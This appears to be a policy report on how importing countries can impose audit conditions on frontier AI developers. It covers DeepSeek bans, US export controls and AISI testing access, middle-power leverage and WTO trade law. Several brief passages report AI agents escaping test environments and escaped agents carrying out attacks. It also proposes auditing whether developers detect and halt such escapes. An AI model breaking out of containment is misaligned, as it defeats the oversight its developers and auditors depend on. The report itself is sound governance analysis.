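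American government contractors now have to make this kind of check for one developer, DeepSeek. They must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied the government with DeepSeek products or products built on its models, or used any to carry out a contract. They must report any they find within three business days (Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026)). Contractors have a good reason to look, because they could lose government business.

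A developer might still evade the rule by distillation, training a new model on another model's answers. The new model contains none of the original weights, so a search for them would find nothing. If the new model is also a frontier model, Canada could require a certificate for it. A smaller model might not be covered by the rule, although it may have learned some of the original's dangerous abilities.

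### Work done abroad

A Canadian company might buy a translation, an engineering drawing or computer code from a Brazilian firm that used an uncertified model. Canada could require the importer to ask for a declaration, but the importer would have almost no way to check it, because the same drawing could come from a certified model, an uncertified one or a person working without AI.

Cotton is easier to trace to its source than text from an AI model. To enforce the American ban on goods made with forced labour in Xinjiang, customs officers can send cotton to a laboratory that looks for chemical signs of where it grew. Some AI developers put a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark, in their models' text, but rewriting the text can remove it. A developer that avoids certification also has little reason to add a watermark.

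Customs officers would therefore have to rely mainly on exporters' records to enforce Trager and colleagues' rule on "any AI involved in product development". Canada would probably do better not to restrict this kind of trade, because the uncertified model would stay abroad and most of its output would be as harmless as the translation. Imported code could be dangerous, but Canada can check it for security flaws without knowing who or what wrote it.

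### How many people use Chinese open models?

An audit condition that covered open weights would affect many American companies that use Chinese models. Much of the evidence about their use comes from OpenRouter, a reseller that gives developers access to hundreds of models and counts the tokens, or pieces of text, that those models read and write. The figures below come from Uren, The Straits Times, National Law Review, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) and Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*.

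| What the figure measures | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter | Mid-2026 | about 61% |
| Open-weight models' share of American token requests on OpenRouter | August 2026 | 60%, mostly for Chinese models |
| Most-used models on OpenRouter | July 2026 | the top five were Chinese and open-weight |
| Most-used models on OpenRouter | October 2026 | the top three were Chinese |
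| Downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models | Mid-2026 | more than 1 billion |
| Qwen's share of new adapted models on Hugging Face | Mid-2026 | about 40% |
| Models adapted from Qwen on Hugging Face | March 2026 | more than 100,000 |

OpenRouter's records cover only part of the market. They leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which probably makes Chinese models look more popular than they are. They also leave out companies that run open models on their own computers, which is why the House report warned that data from services like OpenRouter could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models.

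Business use may also differ from overall use. MacCarthy cites an estimate by the analyst Paul Kedrosky that Chinese open models account for more than a third of enterprise use on OpenRouter, well below their share of all tokens.

A share of tokens can also differ greatly from a share of spending. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If Chinese models handled 60% of the tokens and all the others cost 30 times as much per token, the Chinese models would account for less than 5% of spending (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 30)). If the others cost only five times as much, the Chinese share would be 23%. The developer's loss from a ban depends on this spending, while the disruption to its customers depends more on how much they use the models.

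Downloads are a poor measure of both. One company's computers may download the same model hundreds of times, while another company downloads it once and uses it for a million customers. Many of the adapted models on Hugging Face may be experiments that hardly anyone uses.

Still, a government that plans to require certificates would find it cheaper to do so before its companies depend on uncertified models. The House committees compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The committees think models would be harder to trace, and that replacing a model can take months.

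### What governments have tried

Governments have made different companies responsible for keeping out foreign software, under different laws.

| Measure | Legal basis | Who has to act | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on Kaspersky (2024) | Emergency economic powers, through a 2019 order on technology supply chains | Kaspersky and its resellers | People who keep using old copies |
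| US rule on connected vehicles (2025) | The same powers | Carmakers and importers | Heavy vehicles and most open-source software |
| China's registration of generative AI (2023) | Interim measures from the internet regulator and six other bodies | Companies that offer services to the public | Research and internal use |
| Italy's order against DeepSeek (2025) | EU data-protection law | DeepSeek | Copies of the model on other companies' computers |
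| US order against DeepSeek (2026) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Civilian agencies and their contractors | Private use and other developers' models |

In 2017 the United States barred federal agencies from using products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The 2018 procurement law grew out of that directive, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The Commerce Department later banned sales to anyone in the country from July 2024, and updates from the end of September. Kaspersky closed its American business and moved about a million customers to another company's product.

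That ban worked well partly because antivirus software needs constant updates to recognise new viruses, whereas downloaded model weights keep working without updates. Cutting off later versions would still hurt companies that want the best model, but it would hardly affect a criminal satisfied with the current one.

The connected-vehicle rule covers software inside another product. From model year 2027, it bars passenger cars whose software for automated driving or outside communication comes from companies under Chinese or Russian control. Carmakers and importers must declare that they comply and keep records for ten years. Polestar, a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese parent, warned in 2024 that the proposed rule would keep even its South Carolina-built cars off the American market. So the rule can affect sales, but it is too early to tell how well the authorities can detect false declarations.

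Carmakers are convenient to regulate because there are few of them and they already track parts to recall faulty cars. The rule also exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it for its own use without sharing the changes. A similar exemption in an AI rule could let in many of the models in the table above.

China's system is closer to an audit condition. A company whose AI service could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and register it before offering it to the public. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered. Under official guidance, companies that build on another company's model should choose a registered one, which extends the condition to models inside other products. When the rules took effect in August 2023, Apple removed many apps like ChatGPT from its Chinese app store.

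The number of registrations suggests that developers will accept a check if they can't reach the public without it. But the Chinese review mainly controls the services' output, and most of the registered companies are Chinese and can't easily avoid their own regulator. MacCarthy thinks China could easily adapt the review to restrict models for safety reasons.

On 30 January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But the order concerned DeepSeek's own service, and Microsoft had begun offering DeepSeek's R1 model on its cloud the day before. In June 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which left the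 two companies to decide whether to remove it.

South Korea got DeepSeek to revise its privacy policy. The company suspended new downloads of its app there in February 2025 and resumed them in April, after the revision. An app store can be a useful place to enforce a market-access condition if the developer wants the customers back and knows what it has to change.

Several governments also kept DeepSeek off their own devices. New York and Virginia did so in February 2025, soon after Texas (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025). The US federal order, dated July 2026 and published in October, covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's models, but it does not apply to private businesses or individuals (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Separate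 orders for the military and the intelligence agencies are narrower (Crowell & Moring, *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI*, 2026).

Like the proposed China FIREWALL Act, the order gives DeepSeek no test to pass. Agencies can ask for exceptions if they need a product, and the homeland security secretary will review the order every year (ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026)). The department was mainly concerned that data could reach China, a risk that depends largely on where the model runs. China's commerce ministry called the restrictions discriminatory, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). An audit condition that applied to every developer would be easier to defend.

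Other American moves have been more hesitant. As of June, the administration had held off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, to avoid provoking Beijing (The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026)). The list restricts what American companies send to a listed firm, so it wouldn't have kept DeepSeek's models out of the United States. Zhipu (Z.ai) is on the list, yet one of its models was among the five most popular on OpenRouter in July.

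In November, officials were considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. This would discourage such use without banning it. The newspaper also reported that an American government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. The DeepSeek order wouldn't have prevented this, since it covers only DeepSeek. The House committees want to bar all Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

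Political pressure may already be having some effect. Cursor told the committees that it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk" (Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*). But Cursor's owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models, so Cursor also has a commercial reason to switch.

### Harm before a sale, or without one

Even a perfectly enforced sales rule would miss harm that a model causes before it goes on sale, such as the attacks by escaped agents in the summer of 2026.

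Supporters of market-access conditions can reply that importing countries already look beyond the finished product. An inspector at a drug factory checks whether the equipment is clean, whether staff follow procedures and what they do when a batch fails. Under American law, a medicine counts as adulterated if the factory didn't follow good manufacturing practice, even if nothing is wrong with the tablets. Since 2012, it has also counted as adulterated if the factory's owner refuses or delays an inspection. American officials can then stop the medicine at the border, although they have no power to close a factory in another country.

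Canada could write its AI condition in the same way. To sell any model in Canada, a developer would have to let an auditor examine how it trains and tests all its frontier models, including those it never plans to sell. The auditor would check whether test computers can reach the internet, whether staff get an alert when an agent tries to leave the test environment, and whether they then stop the run. If the developer refused access or left serious faults uncorrected, it could no longer sell its models in Canada, even if the model on sale had passed every test.

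This is a good reply for developers that want to sell in Canada. The largest companies already accepted the idea of outside audits of their controls during training when they signed the White House accord.

An auditor would need to check more than a small sample of runs. Suppose a developer does 400 training and test runs a year, and four of them have an unsafe connection to the internet. An auditor who examines 20 runs at random has an 81% chance of missing all four. The auditor would do better to check the network controls that all the runs share and to require automatic records of every connection. Repeat inspections are also easier for drug inspectors, because a drug factory may work much as it did last year, while an AI developer may have changed its whole testing system.

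Auditing a model can be risky. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to breach other companies' websites. Auditors would therefore need safeguards at least as good as those they demand from developers.

Factory inspection also gives Canada no power over a developer that doesn't want to sell there, or over criminals who use a model from abroad. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The House report describes breaches that autumn at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers more than a year earlier, but that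 couldn't stop others from using it against a bank. If the attacker ran downloaded weights, the last good chance to check the model was before DeepSeek published them in China.

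## Do the countries that buy AI have the leverage?

A ban on uncertified models produces audits only if developers would rather accept an audit than leave the market. Foreign companies have often faced this kind of choice in Europe, and some went further than the law required. In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford used the name "Brussels effect" for companies applying strict EU rules worldwide, without any treaty, because following one set of rules is cheaper than following several.

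If frontier audits spread the same way, a few large importers could set the standard for everyone. But those importers depend on a handful of American companies, and in June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two of the best American models with 90 minutes' notice.

### Bradford's five conditions

Frontier audits meet some of Bradford's conditions better than others.

| Condition | Why it matters | Frontier audits in the EU |
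|---|---|---|
| A large market | Leaving would cost a company a lot | 450 million consumers |
| Regulatory capacity | Officials can detect and punish breaches | Strong legal powers, but an evaluation unit of 36 people |
| Strict rules | A company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the others too | Strict on evaluation, though only Illinois requires an outside audit every year |
| Targets that can't move | Companies can't escape by relocating | A developer that moves abroad must still follow the rules to sell to Europeans |
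| Indivisibility | One version for every market costs less than several | Depends on what the developer has to change |

The last condition is the most disputed for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports both sides. To comply with the EU's data-protection law, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and had little reason to keep a laxer system for everyone else. Christoph argues that AI is different, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write full documentation only for Europe. He makes an exception for frontier models, where the rules may eventually force changes to the model itself. Iradukunda, in a 2025 analysis, thinks the Code of Practice already has this effect and that companies that sign it will follow it everywhere, because its safety measures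 apply to the model and a separate model for each market would cost too much.

A European audit could protect people in Kenya whose government never sees the report, but only if it leads the developer to change the model. Suppose an audit finds that a model helps people make pathogens, and the developer spends $20 million on retraining it. Keeping the old model for the rest of the world wouldn't recover that money, and would add perhaps $30 million a year in maintenance and testing. The developer would therefore sell the safer model everywhere, unless customers outside Europe would pay at least $30 million a year more for the old one. But if the regulator requires only a report, the developer can send it to Brussels and nobody else.

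Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the theory to the EU's draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguished a "de facto" effect, in which companies follow EU rules elsewhere, from a "de jure" effect, in which other governments copy the rules. They tentatively expected both for parts of the Act, and thought the de facto effect most likely for the "high-risk" systems of large American technology companies. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, so it is too early to check that forecast. The duties for general-purpose models, which weren't in the Commission's original draft, began in August 2025 and allow a better test of the theory.

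### What developers did in Europe

Most of the leading Western developers chose to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code by the time the duties began. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the part that calls for outside evaluators. No Chinese developer had signed. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it stayed in Europe, where the Act applies to it with or without the Code.

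This fits Bradford's theory, though signing may have required little change. Several of the companies had already published safety frameworks, and the British and American institutes had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release in 2024. The Code's drafters could build on these practices, so it is hard to tell how much of what the signatories now do worldwide is due to the EU.

Companies have also shown that they can treat Europe separately. Google launched its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones about five months after American ones, and Meta's AI assistant reached Europe about a year and a half after the US. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 excluded people and companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use other companies' products that contained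 those models.

The companies mostly blamed privacy or competition law, so the delays are only indirect evidence about audits. Still, a developer can sell a new model elsewhere first and bring it to Europe later, rather than complying everywhere or leaving Europe for good. People outside Europe then use the model before the European checks are complete.

The de jure effect has been weak. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, counting the EU as one jurisdiction. As of 30 July 2026, none of the nineteen besides the EU had a binding law that required developers to evaluate their models.

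The Commission's slowness to open formal proceedings may also have limited its influence. Until it penalises a developer, companies can only guess how much evaluation it will consider sufficient, and some will underestimate it.

### Eighteen days in June

The European cases all assume that the developer decides whether to sell. In June 2026, the US government took that decision away from Anthropic.

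On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary review of new models. Anthropic gave officials an early look at Fable 5 and worked with them on its risks, according to Mondaq. Anthropic then released the model to the public. Three days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The department never published the letter. Mondaq describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

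The restriction also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone. Even close allies lost access, and many of them had been using Mythos for cybersecurity, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, the following week. At a lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron warned that if the United States "from one day ...", it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them, according to the National Law Review.

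On 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners". The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with more safeguards. In July, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions.

Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that some foreign governments had begun to doubt whether they could depend on American AI. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the loss of access. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the decision showed that the government's own AI export programme was "no longer relevant" to the people in charge (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

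The legal scholar Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter". Anthropic had no published test to pass, and other countries could not know in advance what would protect their access. They could at least have learned this from an American audit requirement with clear criteria.

### Refusing what you are afraid to lose

A country that refuses a model for lack of a certificate loses access to that model, as it did when the Commerce Department cut it off in June. Developers know this, so they may not believe a threat to refuse.

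The threat is more credible when the next-best model is nearly as good. In the earlier example, the developer earns a margin of $0.48 billion a year from the mid-sized market. If its model is worth $5 billion a year to that country's businesses and the best alternative is worth $4 billion, refusing the model would cost the country $1 billion a year, about twice what the developer would lose. If the alternative were worth $4.8 billion, refusal would cost only $0.2 billion, and the country could hold out longer than the developer.

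The alternatives are fairly close to the frontier. Evaluators at NIST judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind it in May 2026. In July they found GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. A company that summarises contracts could probably accept a delay of six to eight months. A hospital trying to find flaws in its software before criminals do might not be able to, if the criminals had the newer model.

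The nearest substitutes for American models are mostly Chinese. According to the National Law Review, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier development and, by one count, all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models. The Review describes Mistral's flagship as a strong open-weight model but not a frontier one. Many national projects are built on American or Chinese models. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and American models underlie more than a third of the national projects that use an open base. A country that rejected an American model because it lacked an audit might end up with a Chinese one that had undergone less outside testing.

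A cut-off also hurts the supplier. The invented developer earns $16 billion a year abroad, so it would lose about $0.8 billion in revenue over eighteen days without foreign sales. It would lose more later if customers start to keep a second supplier ready. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that the order strengthened the desire for "AI sovereignty" in many parts of the world. Each cut-off therefore makes the next one less effective, but other countries may take years to build good alternatives, and an audit rule would be needed before then.

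### Britain's testers and the White House

An importing country might do better to ask for evidence than to refuse the product. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has gathered such evidence since 2023 by testing models before release. It does so with the developers' consent, but in September 2026 it found that this consent might not be enough.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

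Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems first, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the June executive order had already provided for the US government to see models before any other "trusted partner".

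The American reason had some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in government computers is dangerous in anyone's hands, and a few weeks' head start would help the US fix those flaws. But it would also delay other governments' access. If the model went on sale before the British tests were finished, AISI could not warn the developer in time.

The news came while the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was proposing at the UN in New York that AISI play a leading part in AI safety. He wanted a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

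On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). It is unclear how firm the reversal is. Two days later, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the American framework for reviewing models was still unpublished, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it ruled out sharing models with foreign governments.

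This is a problem for mutual recognition as well as for Britain. If Canada and Japan relied on British audits, an American request to two companies could leave all three countries without a current audit. They could reduce this risk by also recognising American audits, provided American evaluators told them enough about the results.

### Tariffs against digital rules

The United States can also punish a country through unrelated trade. Since 2025, it has used tariffs and trade talks to press other governments over their digital rules.

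| Date | Partner | What the partner did or agreed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Canada | Dropped its tax on digital services two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it |
| August 2025 | EU | Promised, together with the US, to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and ruled out charging websites for their use of telecoms networks |
| October 2025 | Malaysia | Promised no digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, and to consult the US before signing digital trade agreements that could harm essential American interests |
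| November 2025 | South Korea | Promised that American companies would face no discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" under its digital laws, including its rules for online platforms |

These promises don't mention frontier audits, but the European and Korean wording is broad. American officials could call a compulsory audit an unnecessary barrier, especially if most of the developers it covered were American. Under the Malaysian clause, Malaysia might have to consult Washington before joining Japan and Australia in accepting one another's AI audits.

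In August 2025, Trump also threatened to raise tariffs on goods from countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory, and to restrict exports of American chips to them. That December, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million. Later that month, the US trade representative named European companies, including Mistral, SAP and Spotify, that could face fees or restrictions. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from entering the country.

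American pressure worked quickly on Canada, which sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, but less well on the EU, which sends about a fifth. Two weeks after the joint statement of August 2025, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business. The Commission also gained its powers to fine developers of general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026, although the EU had just postponed its rules for high-risk systems. American pressure may have contributed to that delay, but the lack of technical standards was reason enough.

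The threat of tariffs has also weakened. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used to impose many of them did not authorise tariffs. He has other legal grounds for imposing them, though most require an investigation or have stricter limits.

### Could middle powers do more together?

Canada might have kept its tax if a dozen other countries had imposed the same one and refused to drop it. For the same reason, many people hope that "middle powers" can cooperate on AI. Schwab and colleagues use the term for jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have a large enough market, or enough influence over their neighbours' rules, to affect how companies sell and deploy models.

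The analyst Anton Leicht is reported to doubt that the countries that buy AI have the leverage. He thinks the United States treats control over its AI industry as a strategic matter, and that the EU could regulate foreign technology in the past partly because few politicians elsewhere were paying attention. He advises middle powers to govern how people use AI on their territory and to stop trying to constrain its developers.

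Much of what Schwab and colleagues found supports him. They looked at provisions for assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on what it found. A count of provisions doesn't measure their quality, and one strong law may do more than ten guidelines. But even if these governments agreed to require the same audit, most would first have to pass a law.

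Kenya and Nigeria, which people rarely think of as AI regulators, are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in the sample. Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments can close many of the gaps at home before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit.

In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including a lack of legal powers to access models and a lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims. AISI's access to models depends on developers' goodwill, and most leading developers have their headquarters outside British jurisdiction. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent verification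 and prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

Such a law would help when a developer was reluctant to give AISI access, but much less when the American government was the obstacle. If British law required OpenAI to hand over a model and American law forbade it, OpenAI would have to keep at least that model out of Britain. American officials might hesitate to cut a large market off from a model, but in June they showed that they were willing to do this to all foreign markets at once.

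Australia's plan may avoid part of this problem. On 10 November, the government announced mandatory requirements for frontier companies operating in Australia, including independent evaluation of their models, and a new regulator to enforce them. A parliamentary committee later recommended embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to the laboratories. It suggested that laboratories training models abroad could meet the requirements through the network of AI safety institutes (Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026)). An American developer might then satisfy Australia with tests by an American institute, without having to send its model out of the United States. None of this is law yet. If it passes, it will test whether a country of about 28 million people can demand an audit without losing access to frontier models.

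### What a group would gain

The EU produces roughly 18% of the world's economic output. Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce about another 12%. If the invented developer's revenue were spread the same way, those five countries would account for less than the 15% of revenue at which certification starts to pay. With the EU, the group would account for 30%, putting $2.4 billion a year at stake, twice the cost of the certificate. Real revenue won't follow output this closely, but the EU's participation would probably determine whether such a group could persuade a developer to get certified.

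Acting as a group would also make retaliation more expensive for the US. It can put a tariff on Canadian goods at a tolerable cost to its own consumers, but tariffs on six large economies would raise far more prices at home. The group could be split, however, because its members sell different things. Washington could offer South Korea a lower tariff on cars if it dropped the audit requirement, and then make Japan a similar offer. Governments made separate deals with Washington in 2025, and each had its own exports to protect.

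Some middle powers have another kind of leverage because they supply the AI industry. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that goes into them. These countries could restrict supplies to uncertified developers, but this would be very risky, because the US could retaliate by withholding the American parts in ASML's machines. The threat is probably more useful for deterring another cut-off than for securing an audit.

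Illinois has fewer than 13 million people, yet it already requires an annual audit. It is in a much easier position than any of these countries because the Commerce Department can't use export controls against an American state, and a developer would find it awkward to withdraw from one. Unless Congress overrides the law, importing countries can benefit from the audit without requiring it themselves. If they act together, they might do best to ask developers for the results in a common form, which would provoke Washington much less than a ban.

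Britain could organise something of this kind in 2027, when it chairs the G20. Burnham wants the group to sign a "Manchester Compact" at its summit that November. One of its four principles is that independent experts can check how developers manage their risks, and he has offered AISI's expertise to other countries (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Both are G20 members, and either could insist on a weaker text.

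The Commons committee wants ministers to publish their objectives for the presidency within three months, including cooperation on access to models and on safety assessments. It also says the search for an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. That seems right for an audit rule too, because a British requirement already in force would give other governments something to recognise even if the compact failed.

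## What trade law allows

A country that requires audits may have to defend the requirement at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members have promised not to restrict one another's trade in certain ways. If Canada passed a law barring all frontier models, Canadian or foreign, until an auditor recognised by Canada had examined them, another government could challenge the law there. Only governments can bring complaints, so OpenAI would need the US government to take up its case.

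Canada could probably defend the law if it treated all developers alike and accepted good audits from abroad. It would have more trouble defending the kind of ban that Trager and colleagues propose, which would depend on the developer's country.

### Is a model a good or a service?

The WTO has separate agreements for goods (the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, or GATT) and services (the General Agreement on Trade in Services, or GATS). Its most detailed rules on testing and certification are in a third agreement, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which covers only goods. Which rules apply to Canada's law therefore depends on whether Canadians get the model as a good or a service.

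| How the model reaches Canadians | Likely status | Agreements that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Inside an imported robot | Good | GATT and the TBT Agreement |
| As an online service | Service | GATS |
| As a download | Disputed | Either set |

WTO members have debated the status of downloaded software since 1998 without settling it. According to the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), they haven't discussed the question for AI specifically. They also avoid the question when they notify one another of new AI rules. Azevedo (2024) found in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* that the EU listed its draft AI Act under a code for information technology, while Kenya listed a code of practice for AI under the customs code for electrical machinery.

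A country's trade obligations on services depend largely on what it has promised. In the sectors it has listed, it must let foreign suppliers in and treat them no worse than its own, subject to any limits it wrote into the list. The WTO counts 141 such lists, treating the EU's as one. Of these, 84 include some computer services and 53 cover the whole sector. A country that left computer services out would have much more freedom to keep foreign online models off its market, though it would still have to treat all foreign countries equally.

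For goods, whether the TBT Agreement covers an audit requirement depends partly on what the auditor examines. Azevedo notes that a WTO panel, in a dispute over the EU's palm oil rules, counted auditing as a form of conformity assessment. An audit of the model inside a robot would fit that category well. An audit of the developer's access logs and staff procedures fits less well, because these aren't characteristics of the robot. In a dispute over seal products, the WTO's Appellate Body said that a production process must have a "sufficient nexus" to a product's characteristics, but didn't say exactly where the limit lies. A requirement to audit models that the developer never sells would be even less connected to the robot. If the TBT Agreement didn't cover such a requirement, Canada would still have to comply with the GATT.

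### Equal treatment

WTO members may not favour one foreign country's goods or services over another's, a rule known as "most-favoured-nation" treatment. They must also treat foreign goods no worse than similar domestic ones. Canada's law applies to every developer, so as written it meets both duties.

A neutrally worded rule can still break trade law. In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove but exempted menthol. Most of the clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, while most of the menthol ones were American. The Appellate Body ruled against the United States in 2012, because menthol also makes smoking more attractive to young people. Canada would have a similar problem if it set its computing threshold just above the largest Canadian model without a safety reason.

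Trager and colleagues' plan would admit a model from a certified country and bar an identical one from an uncertified country. This appears to break the most-favoured-nation rule, so members would have to rely on one of the exceptions in the agreements.

### Standards and recognition

The TBT Agreement requires governments to base their rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. A product rule that follows such a standard and serves an aim such as safety is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation they propose could write the standards.

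This would help less than they hope. Azevedo points out that the presumption covers product rules but not conformity assessment, so the audit itself wouldn't benefit. The organisation would also have to be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. In a dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body said that any country that expresses interest should automatically be invited to join. A small group of allies that chose its own members would fail this test. Trager and colleagues' idea of starting with a small group may make political sense, but it would weaken the group's standards as a legal defence.

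A complainant could also argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is already a suitable standard. Canada could answer that audits under that standard don't include testing models, and the TBT Agreement lets governments depart from a standard that would be ineffective for their purpose.

The services agreement has weaker provisions on standards but a useful rule on recognition. A country may accept licences or certificates for service suppliers from some countries and not others, but it must give the rest a fair chance to show that theirs deserve the same treatment. If Canada accepted British certificates for AI developers and Brazil asked for the same, Canada would have to consider Brazil's evidence, but it could refuse if Brazilian auditors never tested models with the safeguards off. For goods, the TBT Agreement similarly encourages countries to accept one another's checks when they are confident the results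 are equally reliable.

### Is the ban necessary?

If the law breaks one of these duties, Canada can still argue that it needs the law to protect human life or health. For services, it can also cite public order, which might be a better argument for a rule against cyberattacks on banks. Trager and colleagues list four things WTO panels consider when deciding whether a measure is necessary.

The first is the importance of the interest at stake. A panel will accept a heavier restriction for a more important aim, and few aims matter more than preventing mass deaths, so Trager and colleagues have a strong case on this point.

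The panel would next ask how much the law contributes to that aim. Trager and colleagues think trade controls would probably pass "as long as they are effective at mitigating risks from AI", but the complainant would dispute their effectiveness. It could point out that criminals can download an uncertified model from a site abroad, or that auditors disagree about what their tests show.

Canada could make its case before a disaster happened. In 2007, the Appellate Body accepted that Brazil could justify an import ban on retreaded tyres with evidence that the ban was likely to make a material contribution to public health. Brazil still lost, partly because it had exempted some of its neighbours. Canada could show that auditors had found serious faults in, say, 12 of the first 20 models and that developers had corrected ten of them before release. That would be much better evidence than a general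 claim that audits make AI safer.

The third consideration is how much the law restricts trade. A ban on uncertified models is severe, but any developer can avoid it by passing an audit. The restriction would be more severe if the audit took a year or Canada had approved only one auditor.

Updates to an audited model could also cause a dispute. WTO members have discussed how hard it is to regulate digital products whose properties change over time, according to eTrade for all's *Members discuss cybersecurity, intangible digital products, raise over 60 trade concerns*. When a certified product changes, the TBT Agreement limits new checks to those a government needs to be confident that the product still meets the rules. If a short set of tests could give Canada that confidence after a minor update, it couldn't insist on repeating the whole audit.

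Finally, the panel would ask whether Canada could reasonably have used a measure that restricted trade less. The complaining country has to suggest one, and it must give as much protection as Canada wants. Canada could reject some of the obvious suggestions:

- It could let developers publish their own test results, as California does, but then no outsider would have to check them.
- It could require audits only for models that the government buys. Fewer WTO duties apply to government purchases, but the rule wouldn't cover models that banks or private hospitals use.

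Canada would find it much harder to reject an equally thorough foreign audit. A country that wants its audit rule to survive a challenge therefore has both legal and practical reasons to recognise foreign audits.

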